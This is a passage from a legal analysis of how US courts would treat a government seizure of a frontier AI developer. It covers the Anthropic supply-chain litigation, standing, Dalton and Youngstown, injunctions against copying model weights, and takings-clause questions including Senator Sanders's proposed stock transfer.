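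But Katsas was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin was also reviewing an order for every civilian agency to stop using Claude and a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal to sign explains the Pentagon's exclusion fairly well, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a company that makes boots for the army could not buy it for its accounts department. Lin's finding of retaliation is more convincing for those measures.

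Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not". An argument that Anthropic fell outside the definition would also fit what Henderson said in May and be close to Lin's reading of the older statute.

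### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Its opposition is unsurprising because CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its members include the kind of companies that would have to work under the rule.

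Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit is likely to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, though, and three cases are little basis for a forecast. The rehearing petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

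The California case may also continue. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of it. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

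Both judgments can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, because the 2018 law covers both. It cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in unrelated business, and other agencies cannot carry out Trump's order.

### From refusing to buy to taking over

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so the example company has no right to sell to the military on its own terms. If the September ruling stands, officials can also bar contractors from using its model in Pentagon work. But that freedom to choose makes it harder to argue that a seizure is necessary. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

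Katsas's answer on speech would also help the government less in a seizure. The majority considered the exclusion lawful because the Pentagon was setting terms for its own purchases. A company that rejects a contract term normally loses the contract and carries on with its other business. Once officers occupy the example company, it can no longer refuse the deal, and the government has to justify taking something rather than declining to buy it.

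Lin's retaliation ruling would protect the example company only if officials acted because of what it had said. Officials made that easy to prove in Anthropic's case by expressing their anger publicly. A more careful administration could cite only military need in a short order, or apply the same order to every frontier developer. The company might then have no retaliation claim, and would have to rely on the limits that apply regardless of motive.

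Due process would be easier to invoke against a seizure, because the example company would be losing property and would not need to prove damage to its reputation. The dispute would be about when the government had to give notice. Lin required it in advance because she saw no emergency, while the D.C. Circuit accepted it afterward. A supplier that wins a late hearing can return to the approved list, but a late hearing would be of little use to the example company once the government had its model weights.

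The February posts hinted that the government might force Anthropic to keep working. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Neither court had to decide whether officials could enforce those demands, because Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition. If it had refused, the government would have needed another law to compel it, because the two supply chain statutes only let the Pentagon exclude a supplier.

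## How courts would review a takeover defended as national security

Suppose federal officers arrive at the example company's San Francisco office on a Monday morning. The defense secretary, at the president's direction, has instructed them in writing to take possession of the company's facilities and copy its model weights. The secretary writes that national security requires this, refers to classified intelligence and cites the 1948 plant-seizure law. That law allows a seizure only after a company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order, and no agency has placed one. The company's lawyers want a judge to stop the copying that morning.

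### Who can sue, and whom

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The example company clearly has standing because it has lost its offices and control of its files. It could also have sued before the officers arrived, because an imminent threat counts as an injury. A company's best chance to get to court before a takeover would be during an ultimatum like Hegseth's, which gave Anthropic three days.

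If the government installs new managers at the company, they could tell its lawyers to drop a suit challenging the takeover. The shareholders would then want to sue, but a claim over an injury to a company normally belongs to the company, even if the injury makes its shares worthless. Shareholders would be in a better position to sue if the government took their shares. They may also be able to argue that the takeover violated the separation of powers. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court let shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bring such a claim, even though a statute had transferred shareholders' rights to the agency running the companies.

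The cloud provider can sue if officers seize its servers, though a provider with large federal contracts may prefer not to. Employees have the weakest case as long as they can resign.

All the plaintiffs would sue the defense secretary and the officers involved, because courts avoid issuing orders to a president. Nobody can sue the government without its consent, but *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949) allows suits against officials who exceed their statutory powers or violate the Constitution, on the theory that such officials are not acting for the government.

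### What the company could claim

The example company's most convenient claim comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful or unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. The president is not an agency under that law, so the government would argue that the president alone made the decision. That argument worked in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), where the defense secretary had only made recommendations. The company has a stronger case because the secretary's own instructions put officers in the building. The APA also exempts military authority exercised "in the field in time of war", but the government would struggle to show that this covers an office in San Francisco.

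The company could also argue, as the steel companies did in 1952, that the president had no constitutional power to order the seizure. Courts will hear such a claim even if no statute authorizes the lawsuit, but *Dalton* makes it harder to bring. In that case, Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. A 1990 law let the president accept or reject a list of military bases to close. The challengers said that officials had drawn up the list improperly and that the president violated the law, and therefore the Constitution, by accepting it. The Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It treated the claim as purely statutory and refused to review it because the 1990 law did not limit the president's choice.

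In August and September 2025, three panels of the D.C. Circuit gave *Dalton* a much wider effect. The first case, *Global Health Council v. Trump*, concerned foreign aid that Congress had appropriated and the administration was withholding. The panel held, by two votes to one, that aid groups could not sue directly under the Constitution, because they accused the government of breaking statutes and the government claimed statutory authority. Two days later another panel applied the same rule to a suit over the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in September a third applied it to a suit over $20 billion in canceled climate grants. Judge Katsas was in the majority in all three cases. Judge Rao joined him in the second and third, and the two also formed the majority that ruled against Anthropic in September 2026.

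If *Dalton* blocked the constitutional claim, the company could still bring an ultra vires claim, arguing that officials had acted outside any power the law gave them. The Supreme Court set a severe test for such claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Jacobi and Monast note in *Unlawful but Unreviewable* that the agency must have gone completely beyond the powers Congress gave it and done something that a statute specifically forbids. In a brief in a federal labor case, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued that this test applies only where Congress has limited judicial review. If that is right, the company's claim would be much easier to prove.

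The full D.C. Circuit has not settled how far *Dalton* reaches, despite having chances to do so. In June it sent the consumer bureau case back to the trial judge while keeping the appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), decided on August 4, six of ten judges upheld the main part of an injunction protecting the climate grants because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably violated a statute. The judges split evenly on the remaining grounds and did not rule on *Dalton*. *Global Health Council* therefore still binds the circuit's panels.

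The example company could avoid that precedent by suing in San Francisco. Judge Florence Pan, who dissented in *Global Health Council*, thought the ruling conflicted with *Murphy Co. v. Biden*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision. But Judge Lin also relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim. To avoid the same result, the example company's lawyers should name the 1948 law in their complaint and explain which of its conditions the government skipped.

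### Would *Dalton* have defeated the steel companies?

Critics of the 2025 rulings say that under the same reasoning, Truman could have kept the steel mills. Jacobi and Monast, environmental lawyers, argue that officials can now escape a separation-of-powers claim by pointing to almost any statute that gives them some discretion. Jacobi worked on a brief supporting the aid groups, so they are not neutral. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* makes a similar argument. When the Supreme Court said that not every excess of statutory authority violates the Constitution, it did not mean that none ever does.

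*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case, involved statutes. Justice Burton wrote that Congress had provided the president with at least two procedures for such an emergency. A judge must also read statutes to apply Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

Katsas defended the new rule when the D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to rehear the foreign aid case. He reasoned that the claim was statutory because it depended on whether the law required the president to spend the money. The panel also worried that plaintiffs would relabel every statutory complaint as a constitutional one to get around limits Congress had placed on lawsuits. This worry is reasonable, because plaintiffs can restate almost any claim that an official broke a law as a claim that the official usurped Congress's power.

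The steel companies would still have won *Youngstown*, because Truman's lawyers admitted that the government had not met the conditions of the seizure statutes and relied instead on the president's constitutional powers. *Dalton* distinguished *Youngstown* on that ground, and so did the panel in the consumer bureau case, which called the claim in *Youngstown* "entirely constitutional".

But if Truman's lawyers had cited the 1948 law and argued that he had complied with it closely enough, the companies' case would have depended on what that law allowed. Under *Global Health Council*, they would then have lost their constitutional claim. They would probably have lost an ultra vires claim too, because Jackson found no statute that expressly barred the president from seizing a steel mill. So although the critics are wrong about the case Truman's lawyers argued, they are right about one that a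 careful president could easily create. The defense secretary's instructions at the example company cite the 1948 law for this reason.

The steel companies would still have had other claims. They wanted their own mills back, whereas the plaintiffs in the 2025 cases wanted the government to keep spending money or running an agency. An officer who takes property without legal authority deprives the owner of it without due process, which violates the Constitution regardless of *Dalton*'s holding on the separation of powers. The APA might also have allowed courts to review a seizure by the commerce secretary. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, which granted a second injunction, explains that even the aid groups could continue with statutory claims after the panel amended its opinion. The extension of *Dalton* would probably rule out the example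 company's simplest argument but leave it with others.

### How far judges defer

The government would argue that courts are not competent to second-guess a military decision based on secret intelligence. Judges defer to the executive on facts, such as how badly the armed forces need a model or what a rival state could do with one. They defer much less on whether the law gives the president a particular power.

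How much of a takeover a court will review can depend on the wording of the statute. In 1918 Congress let President Wilson take over the country's telephone systems whenever he thought it necessary for national security. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the takeover had been necessary, because Congress had left that judgment to the president. The Selective Service Act of 1948 also lets the president decide whether national security requires prompt delivery of materials for the armed forces. But it allows a seizure only if a company fails to fill a government order, and a judge can check whether the government placed one.

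Government lawyers would probably begin with *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a civilian laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial, and said that courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude in military affairs unless Congress provides otherwise. But Egan wanted access to government secrets, and nobody has a right to a clearance, whereas the example company would be objecting to government interference with its own property.

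*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is more useful to the government because officials in that case had a questionable motive. Five justices upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's earlier statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security justification. The ruling would make it harder for the example company to show that officials were punishing it for its opinions. But the Court was reviewing the exclusion of foreigners under a statute that gives the president very broad discretion over who may enter. It also interpreted the statute for itself before accepting the president's reasons.

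In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese parent company to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with data on 170 million American users. This case comes closest to a takeover because it was about who may control a technology company. But Congress wrote the law to address foreign control, and the law did not give the company to the government. A president who seizes an American company without a statute can't rely on Congress's judgment in the same way.

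In other national security cases, courts have deferred to the government but still reviewed its actions. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the government was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, and wanted judges to accept a Pentagon official's written summary of the evidence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in the lead opinion that Hamdi was entitled to know the factual basis for his detention and to challenge it before a neutral decision-maker. She also wrote that the government could use hearsay and benefit from a presumption that its evidence was accurate. A company that has lost its property has a weaker claim to a hearing than a man in a military prison, but the government would struggle to argue that the company was entitled to no hearing at all.

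*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied the same principle to business property. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute said that courts could not review the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The court ruled that the government should have notified Ralls, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond before taking away its property.

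An American AI developer should be entitled to at least the protections that *Ralls* gave a Chinese-owned company: notice, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it. But *Ralls* guarantees only a fair procedure. The company never saw the classified evidence, the court did not decide whether its wind farms were dangerous, and the company later settled and sold them. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic also shows that judges may accept notice given after the government has acted if they find the matter urgent.

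The example company would have the same problem with secret evidence, because a judge can read classified material in private, but the company's lawyers then cannot correct mistakes in it. In *TikTok*, the justices avoided the problem by declining to rely on classified material the government had submitted. The government can also refuse to disclose evidence under the state secrets privilege, which removes that evidence from the case. If a court cannot try the dispute without that evidence, whoever already has the property may get to keep it. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), which concerned a canceled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented a court from deciding who was at fault, and the Supreme Court left each side with what it already had. That ruling was about a government contract, and a judge should not extend it to a seizure, because that would reward the government for taking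 the property first.

Secrecy matters less when a case depends on what a statute means. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send the National Guard to Chicago under a law that applies when the president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the military and that the government had not shown it had authority to use the military there. The majority therefore did not have to decide how bad conditions in the city were. The example company's lawyers could similarly accept everything in the intelligence reports and still point out that no agency placed the order the 1948 law requires.

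Congress can limit the courts' role if it says so clearly. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the CIA director fire any employee whose dismissal he considered advisable. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review such a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still hear the employee's constitutional claims. In a takeover case, judges would still weigh public and private interests before ordering a remedy, so a company could prove a constitutional violation and not get an injunction.

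### Payment instead of an injunction

If a valid statute authorizes the government to take property, the owner usually cannot get an injunction. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts should not block a taking if the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. A court might still strike down the statute for another reason, such as a violation of free speech. But if the example company's only complaint was that it had not yet been paid, a judge would leave it to sue for compensation.

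An unauthorized seizure is different, because a promise of payment does not give officials a power that Congress withheld. In the steel case, Black doubted that the companies could recover money for such a seizure. But *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) later held that officials can act unlawfully and still have enough authority to make the government liable for a taking. Government lawyers could then argue that the example company will be paid either way and does not need an injunction. Black's other reason, that the damage from a stranger running the business is hard to measure, is a good answer. The company can also argue that paying compensation should not free officials from limits Congress set.

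The government may also try to move the case to another court. The Tucker Act of 1887 sends most claims for more than $10,000 against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and generally cannot order officials out of a building. In 2025 the administration began arguing that lawsuits over canceled grants were really contract disputes and belonged there. As Anderson (2025) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government*, that court does not readily grant early injunctions, so the government's action would probably remain in effect while the parties argue about whether it was legal.

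The argument has often worked. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *Department of Education v. California* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five mid-Atlantic states, rejected the claim that a dispute over climate grants was really about the separation of powers. The D.C. Circuit's August judgment supports the opposite view. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* interprets it as implying that ordinary federal trial courts can hear such cases when plaintiffs rely on a statute, but says the Supreme Court might disagree.

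The example company has no contract with the military, so its demand to get its offices back does not depend on one. Anthropic would be in a weaker position because it did have a contract, and the government could describe a demand for an unrestricted model as a disagreement over license terms. Officials might even try to create a contract by issuing a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act, and then treat whatever followed as a dispute about price and performance. A judge would probably reject that argument if officers had occupied the building, but it would be more convincing if the only dispute were over usage limits.

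A company cannot safely pursue an injunction and compensation at the same time. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim for compensation while a lawsuit based on largely the same facts is pending in another court. The company has six years to file in the Court of Federal Claims, so its lawyers would normally seek the injunction first and seek compensation only if they lost.

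In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that block a policy for everyone, and should give complete relief only to the plaintiffs. This would matter little if the government seized one company, since an order to return its offices and stop copying its weights would be complete relief. If the president ordered the seizure of every frontier developer, each would have to sue or join a class action, although *CASA* did not decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's decision for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. The ruling has also given the government a reason to reopen old injunctions. According to Mealey's *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal* (2026), it was one of the developments the trial judge had to consider in the case over firings at the Consumer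 Financial Protection Bureau.

### Before the copy leaves the building

The example company has very little time to get a court ruling. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in under half an hour. Even if security controls slow the officers down, they could finish within hours. In 1952 the steel companies could wait weeks for a ruling because a court could give the mills back.

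The company's lawyers would ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within hours and, in urgent cases, without hearing from the government. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer, the company would need to show that it will probably win, that it faces harm a later judgment cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it.

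The government has a serious argument that the harm is only financial. If the government keeps its copy secret, the company can go on selling access to everyone else, and a court could later award a license fee. The company would answer that a fee could not undo a use it had refused to allow. A judge is more likely to accept this if the company also has a plausible free speech claim, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. The company could also argue that each new copy makes a leak more likely, and that a leak could permanently destroy the secret.

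The wording of the order would matter as much as its timing. If a judge only told the officers to leave, they could take the weights with them. A better order would forbid copying, require officials to list every copy already made, and place those copies under seal. It would also cover government contractors and any new model built from the weights. Officials caught hiding a copy could be punished for contempt.

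The government would appeal the same day, and could reach the Supreme Court within the week. The foreign aid dispute shows how an early ruling can settle a case in practice. After the aid groups won their second injunction, the Supreme Court suspended part of it on September 26, 2025, which let the administration withhold about $4 billion that was due to expire four days later. If the justices lifted the restraining order in the example company's case even for an afternoon, the officers could finish copying the weights before any court decided whether the seizure was lawful.

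Keeping the order in place usually only delays the government, because the weights will still be there if it wins. But in an emergency like the imminent cyberattack, that delay could do irreversible harm. A judge might then let a few government engineers examine the model on the company's own machines, under supervision, without taking a copy. If officials rejected that arrangement, they would have to explain why an emergency that would last hours required giving them a copy to keep.

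## Which forms of control count as a taking of property

If no court stops a takeover, the owners can still demand compensation, but only if the government has taken their property. If it merely restricts how they use it, it usually owes them nothing. During the Second World War, the government had to compensate the owner of coal mines it had seized, even though the mines' managers stayed in place. It owed nothing to the owners of gold mines that it closed for more than two years.

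### The test

A judge first asks whether the owner has property at all. The Constitution does not define the word, so courts rely mostly on state law. Offices, servers and shares clearly qualify, but the hope of winning a federal contract does not.

The judge then asks whether the government appropriated the property or only regulated it. The government appropriates property when it takes possession, ownership or use of it, for itself or for someone else. An appropriation is a taking even if the government takes very little and has an excellent reason. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by requiring her to allow cable television equipment on her roof. If the government only regulated the property, the judge usually weighs several factors, and the owner usually loses.

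Finally, the government may not take property without a public purpose, even if it pays. Few takings fail this requirement, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data that a "conceivable public character" is enough. The Court found a public purpose there even though the owner's competitors might benefit most directly. The Pentagon could therefore have a public purpose for giving the example company's weights to a rival contractor, but a president would not have one for giving them to a friend's company purely as a favor.

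### When the managers stay

On May 1, 1943, with coal miners threatening a national strike, President Roosevelt ordered the interior secretary to take possession of the mines. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mines until October 12. The company's own officials kept running them, as the steel companies' presidents would when the government seized the steel mills in 1952. The government later disputed that it owed Pewee anything.

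In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had taken the mines, though they split over what it owed. The government had made mine officials agree to act as its agents, posted placards reading "United States Property!" and flown the American flag at every mine. Justice Black refused to assume that this was a sham.

If officers seized the example company and left its chief executive in place, they would still have taken it, because the chief executive would now be working for the government. A careful administration might avoid the flags and placards, leave the company's name and bank accounts alone, and install a federal "adviser" who must approve every decision. It could cite *Pewee Coal* to argue that this was not a taking, since Black relied heavily on what the government had proclaimed in that case. But he also wrote that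 the government became the proprietor by taking "possession and operating control", and a judge who looked at who actually made the decisions would probably find a taking.

### Taking part of the property

The government can take property from a business without occupying it. A Depression-era program made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to prop up prices. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that the government sold the raisins or gave them away, and returned any profit to the farmers. Two growers, Marvin and Laura Horne, refused to take part, and the government fined them.

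In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, any proceeds the growers got back counted toward their compensation, but there was still a taking. The government also could not make growers give up raisins as a condition of selling the rest across state lines. Eight justices agreed that the raisin program was a taking, according to a New York Times report. Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without being an appropriation, but he wrote that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends.

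*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended this reasoning to access. California let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The growers kept their land, but the Court held that the state had appropriated their right to keep people out.

This is a problem for Thomas Geoghegan's claim that putting federal appointees on AI companies' boards takes no property, because the growers in *Cedar Point* also remained owners. But their case concerned entry onto land, and a board seat is less obviously an invasion of property. The government would be safer making access a condition of a license. According to Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*, Roberts said the government may still require inspections as a condition of permits and licenses. Congress could try this with a license to release frontier models.

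### Regulation, destruction and war

Courts usually decide whether a regulation is a taking by applying the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action, and it found no taking. A temporary limit on who may use a model, like the one on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, would come under this test and would very probably not be a taking. A permanent ban on selling a company's only model would be a much closer case.

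Owners have a harder case in wartime. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to copper and other metals the military needed. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken any property, because it had not occupied the mines or used their equipment. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the order had the same practical consequences as temporary possession. He had a point, since an owner loses the use of the mine either way. But the majority's distinction is still the law, and *Horne* reinforced it.

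In a major war, the government could close the example company's consumer business to free its rented chips for more urgent customers. *Central Eureka* suggests that the government would owe the company nothing for doing so. If the government used the chips itself, it would have to pay whoever had the right to them.

The government may also destroy property to keep it from an enemy. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, American army engineers demolished oil companies' terminals there. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court held that the Constitution did not require payment for the terminals. It distinguished *Russell*, in which the army had taken steamers for its own use during the Civil War. The government could rely on *Caltex* if officers wiped the example company's servers to keep an invading force from capturing the weights, but not if they copied the weights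 for government engineers to use.

Marien's *TakeTok*, a 2024 study of the TikTok law, describes a related exception for property that a legislature validly declares dangerous. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), for example, the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the making and sale of beer without paying the brewer. This exception is probably the best legal argument for Spencer Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners of AI companies nothing. If Congress banned private possession of models above some level of danger, it might not have to pay their owners.

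But Kansas closed the brewery without taking over its business. A government that took a dangerous model for its own use would struggle to defend the takeover as a ban. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissionable material and promised private owners just compensation, even though the material was clearly dangerous.

### Whether model weights are property

The main case on secret information is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress let the agency disclose much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the takings clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did.

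The Court used a standard definition of a trade secret: information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it. The example company's weights easily fit that definition. But the owner has to guard the secret, so a developer that publishes its weights no longer has a trade secret the government could take.

Trade secrecy matters more to AI companies than to most others. Musser writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that it is often the only legal protection for their intellectual property, because copyright is unlikely to cover weights and many training advances are too abstract or incremental to patent.

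Even so, Monsanto lost on much of its data, because the result depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when the company submitted it. From October 1978, the statute specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data, so they couldn't reasonably expect more secrecy than that. Monsanto also lost on data submitted before October 1972, because the law didn't yet guarantee confidentiality and pesticides had long been a regulated industry. Between those dates, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. The Court said that using or disclosing the data might be a taking only if Monsanto had submitted it during that period.

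The example company hasn't given its weights to anyone, so the government can't claim that the company accepted conditions on their use. Congress could change this for future models by requiring developers to deposit their weights with an agency before release and stating that the military may use them. A developer that complied would have trouble claiming a taking.

*Horne* limits this tactic. Roberts treated the right to sell a hazardous pesticide as a benefit the government could grant in exchange for information, but he did not see selling raisins that way. A frontier model that can help someone break into a computer network looks more like the pesticide. *Monsanto* also requires the condition to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Safety testing is closely related to deciding whether to allow a model on the market, but letting the Pentagon use it in drones has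 little to do with that decision. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether the government may ever demand trade secrets in return for a license.

### The dispute over patents

Patents are less clearly protected than trade secrets. In 2006 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, held that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. In 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel. Musser concludes from these rulings that the takings clause may not protect patents.

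Good authority also supports treating patents as property under the takings clause. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court said its decision should not be read as holding otherwise. In *Horne*, Chief Justice Roberts quoted an 1882 case that said the government must compensate owners for using a patented invention, just as it must for using private land. The owners' argument seems stronger, but the dispute would matter little in a takeover because 28 U.S.C. 1498 already entitles patent owners to compensation.

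### What a copy takes away

The government would argue that it takes nothing when it copies a company's weights, because the company still has them, whereas seizing a delivery truck leaves the owner without it. It could quote a principle that *Monsanto* repeats from an older case, that whether something is a taking depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain.

In *Monsanto*, the Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so the owner loses that property once others may use the information. The data remained useful to Monsanto, but the Court considered this irrelevant because their value lay in exclusive access.

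The government could reply that it doesn't compete with the example company. Monsanto was worried about rival pesticide makers, and a copy on a classified Pentagon network wouldn't help the company's rivals. Justice O'Connor, who dissented in part in *Monsanto*, thought it important to distinguish public disclosure from use inside the agency. She would have found a taking if the EPA had published the oldest data, but she wanted more facts about what Monsanto expected before deciding whether internal use was also a taking.

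An owner would most easily win a takings claim if the government published its secrets. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have exposed tobacco companies' formulas. One of the two judges in the majority thought that publishing a secret destroys the property entirely and is automatically a taking. The other would apply that automatic rule only to land, but found a taking under the *Penn Central* factors.

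A secret government copy is harder to classify. The Pentagon is a potential customer that would no longer need to buy access, so the company loses at least those sales. It also loses the power to refuse a use, which is part of the right to exclude. The government's best technical argument is that *Horne* concerned physical goods, while the Court applied the *Penn Central* test to Monsanto's data. But Monsanto handed over its data in exchange for a registration, and copying files over the owner's objection looks much more like the demand for raisins in *Horne*.

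Even under *Penn Central*, a company that had guarded its weights and accepted no conditions would probably win, though it might not win much money.

### Half the stock

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would require any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50% of its stock, whatever its charter or bylaws say. The bill offers existing shareholders no compensation. The example company would double its share count. If the market value of the business stayed at $500 billion, the existing shareholders' stake would fall to $250 billion, and an engineer's $2 million in shares would be worth $1 million.

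The bill would impose this tax again whenever the company issued stock, including stock for employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. If the example company gave its engineers ten new shares, it would owe the Treasury another ten shares.

The government would receive half of every class of stock. At Anthropic, this would apparently include half of the co-founders' special voting stock. A federal commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as it could. Those directors could put goals such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it.

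Before the text came out, Somin argued that the government can't avoid the takings clause by letting the owner keep half, just as it couldn't take half a house without paying. The raisin program is a close parallel because the government could demand up to half of a farmer's crop, according to *Horne v. Department of Agriculture II* (2015), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's announcement of its brief for the growers.

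A judge would probably regard the bill as an appropriation of half of each company. Supporters can reply that it takes no existing share from anyone and that companies dilute their shareholders all the time by issuing stock, which is a better answer than Somin allows. But a company normally gets money, work or another business in exchange for new shares, and here it would get nothing. The old owners would also lose half their voting power.

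### Whether a tax can be a taking

The bill calls the measure an "excise tax", and the Supreme Court has long held that taxes are not takings, even at high rates. The top federal income tax rate was 94% in 1944 and 1945, so it is hard to argue that 50% is too much in itself.

Somin replies that the name can't matter, because the government could otherwise take a house and call it a tax payable in land. The Court's decisions partly support this. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), the Court accepted that a supposed tax might be so arbitrary that it is really a confiscation. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a Minnesota county sold a woman's home for $40,000 to collect a $15,000 tax debt and kept all the money. The Court unanimously held that she had a valid claim that the county had taken the other $25,000. But the debt itself was lawful, so the Court didn't decide when a tax set by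 Congress is too high.

A more useful test is whether the owner can pay in money. An ordinary tax creates a debt, and the taxpayer chooses what to sell to pay it. The bill accepts only newly issued shares, so the example company could not keep control by paying cash, even if it had $250 billion. The fund would not have to sell the shares to make its yearly payments to the public, so the government could keep its votes indefinitely. Sanders wants the votes so that the government can block harmful decisions. That is a serious public purpose, but the government doesn't need that power to raise revenue.

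Congress could make the plan much harder to challenge as a taking by taxing AI companies in cash, perhaps over many years, and letting them pay in nonvoting stock if they preferred. The public would still get its dividend without the government gaining any control over the companies.

Such a tax could still face a different constitutional objection. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be absurd for a tax on AI stock. The tax in Sanders's bill is presented as a tax on "AI activity" rather than wealth, and the Court upheld an early corporate tax in 1911 as an excise on doing business. But that tax was 1% of yearly income above $5,000, and a charge of half the company looks much more like a tax on owning it.

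### TikTok's forced sale

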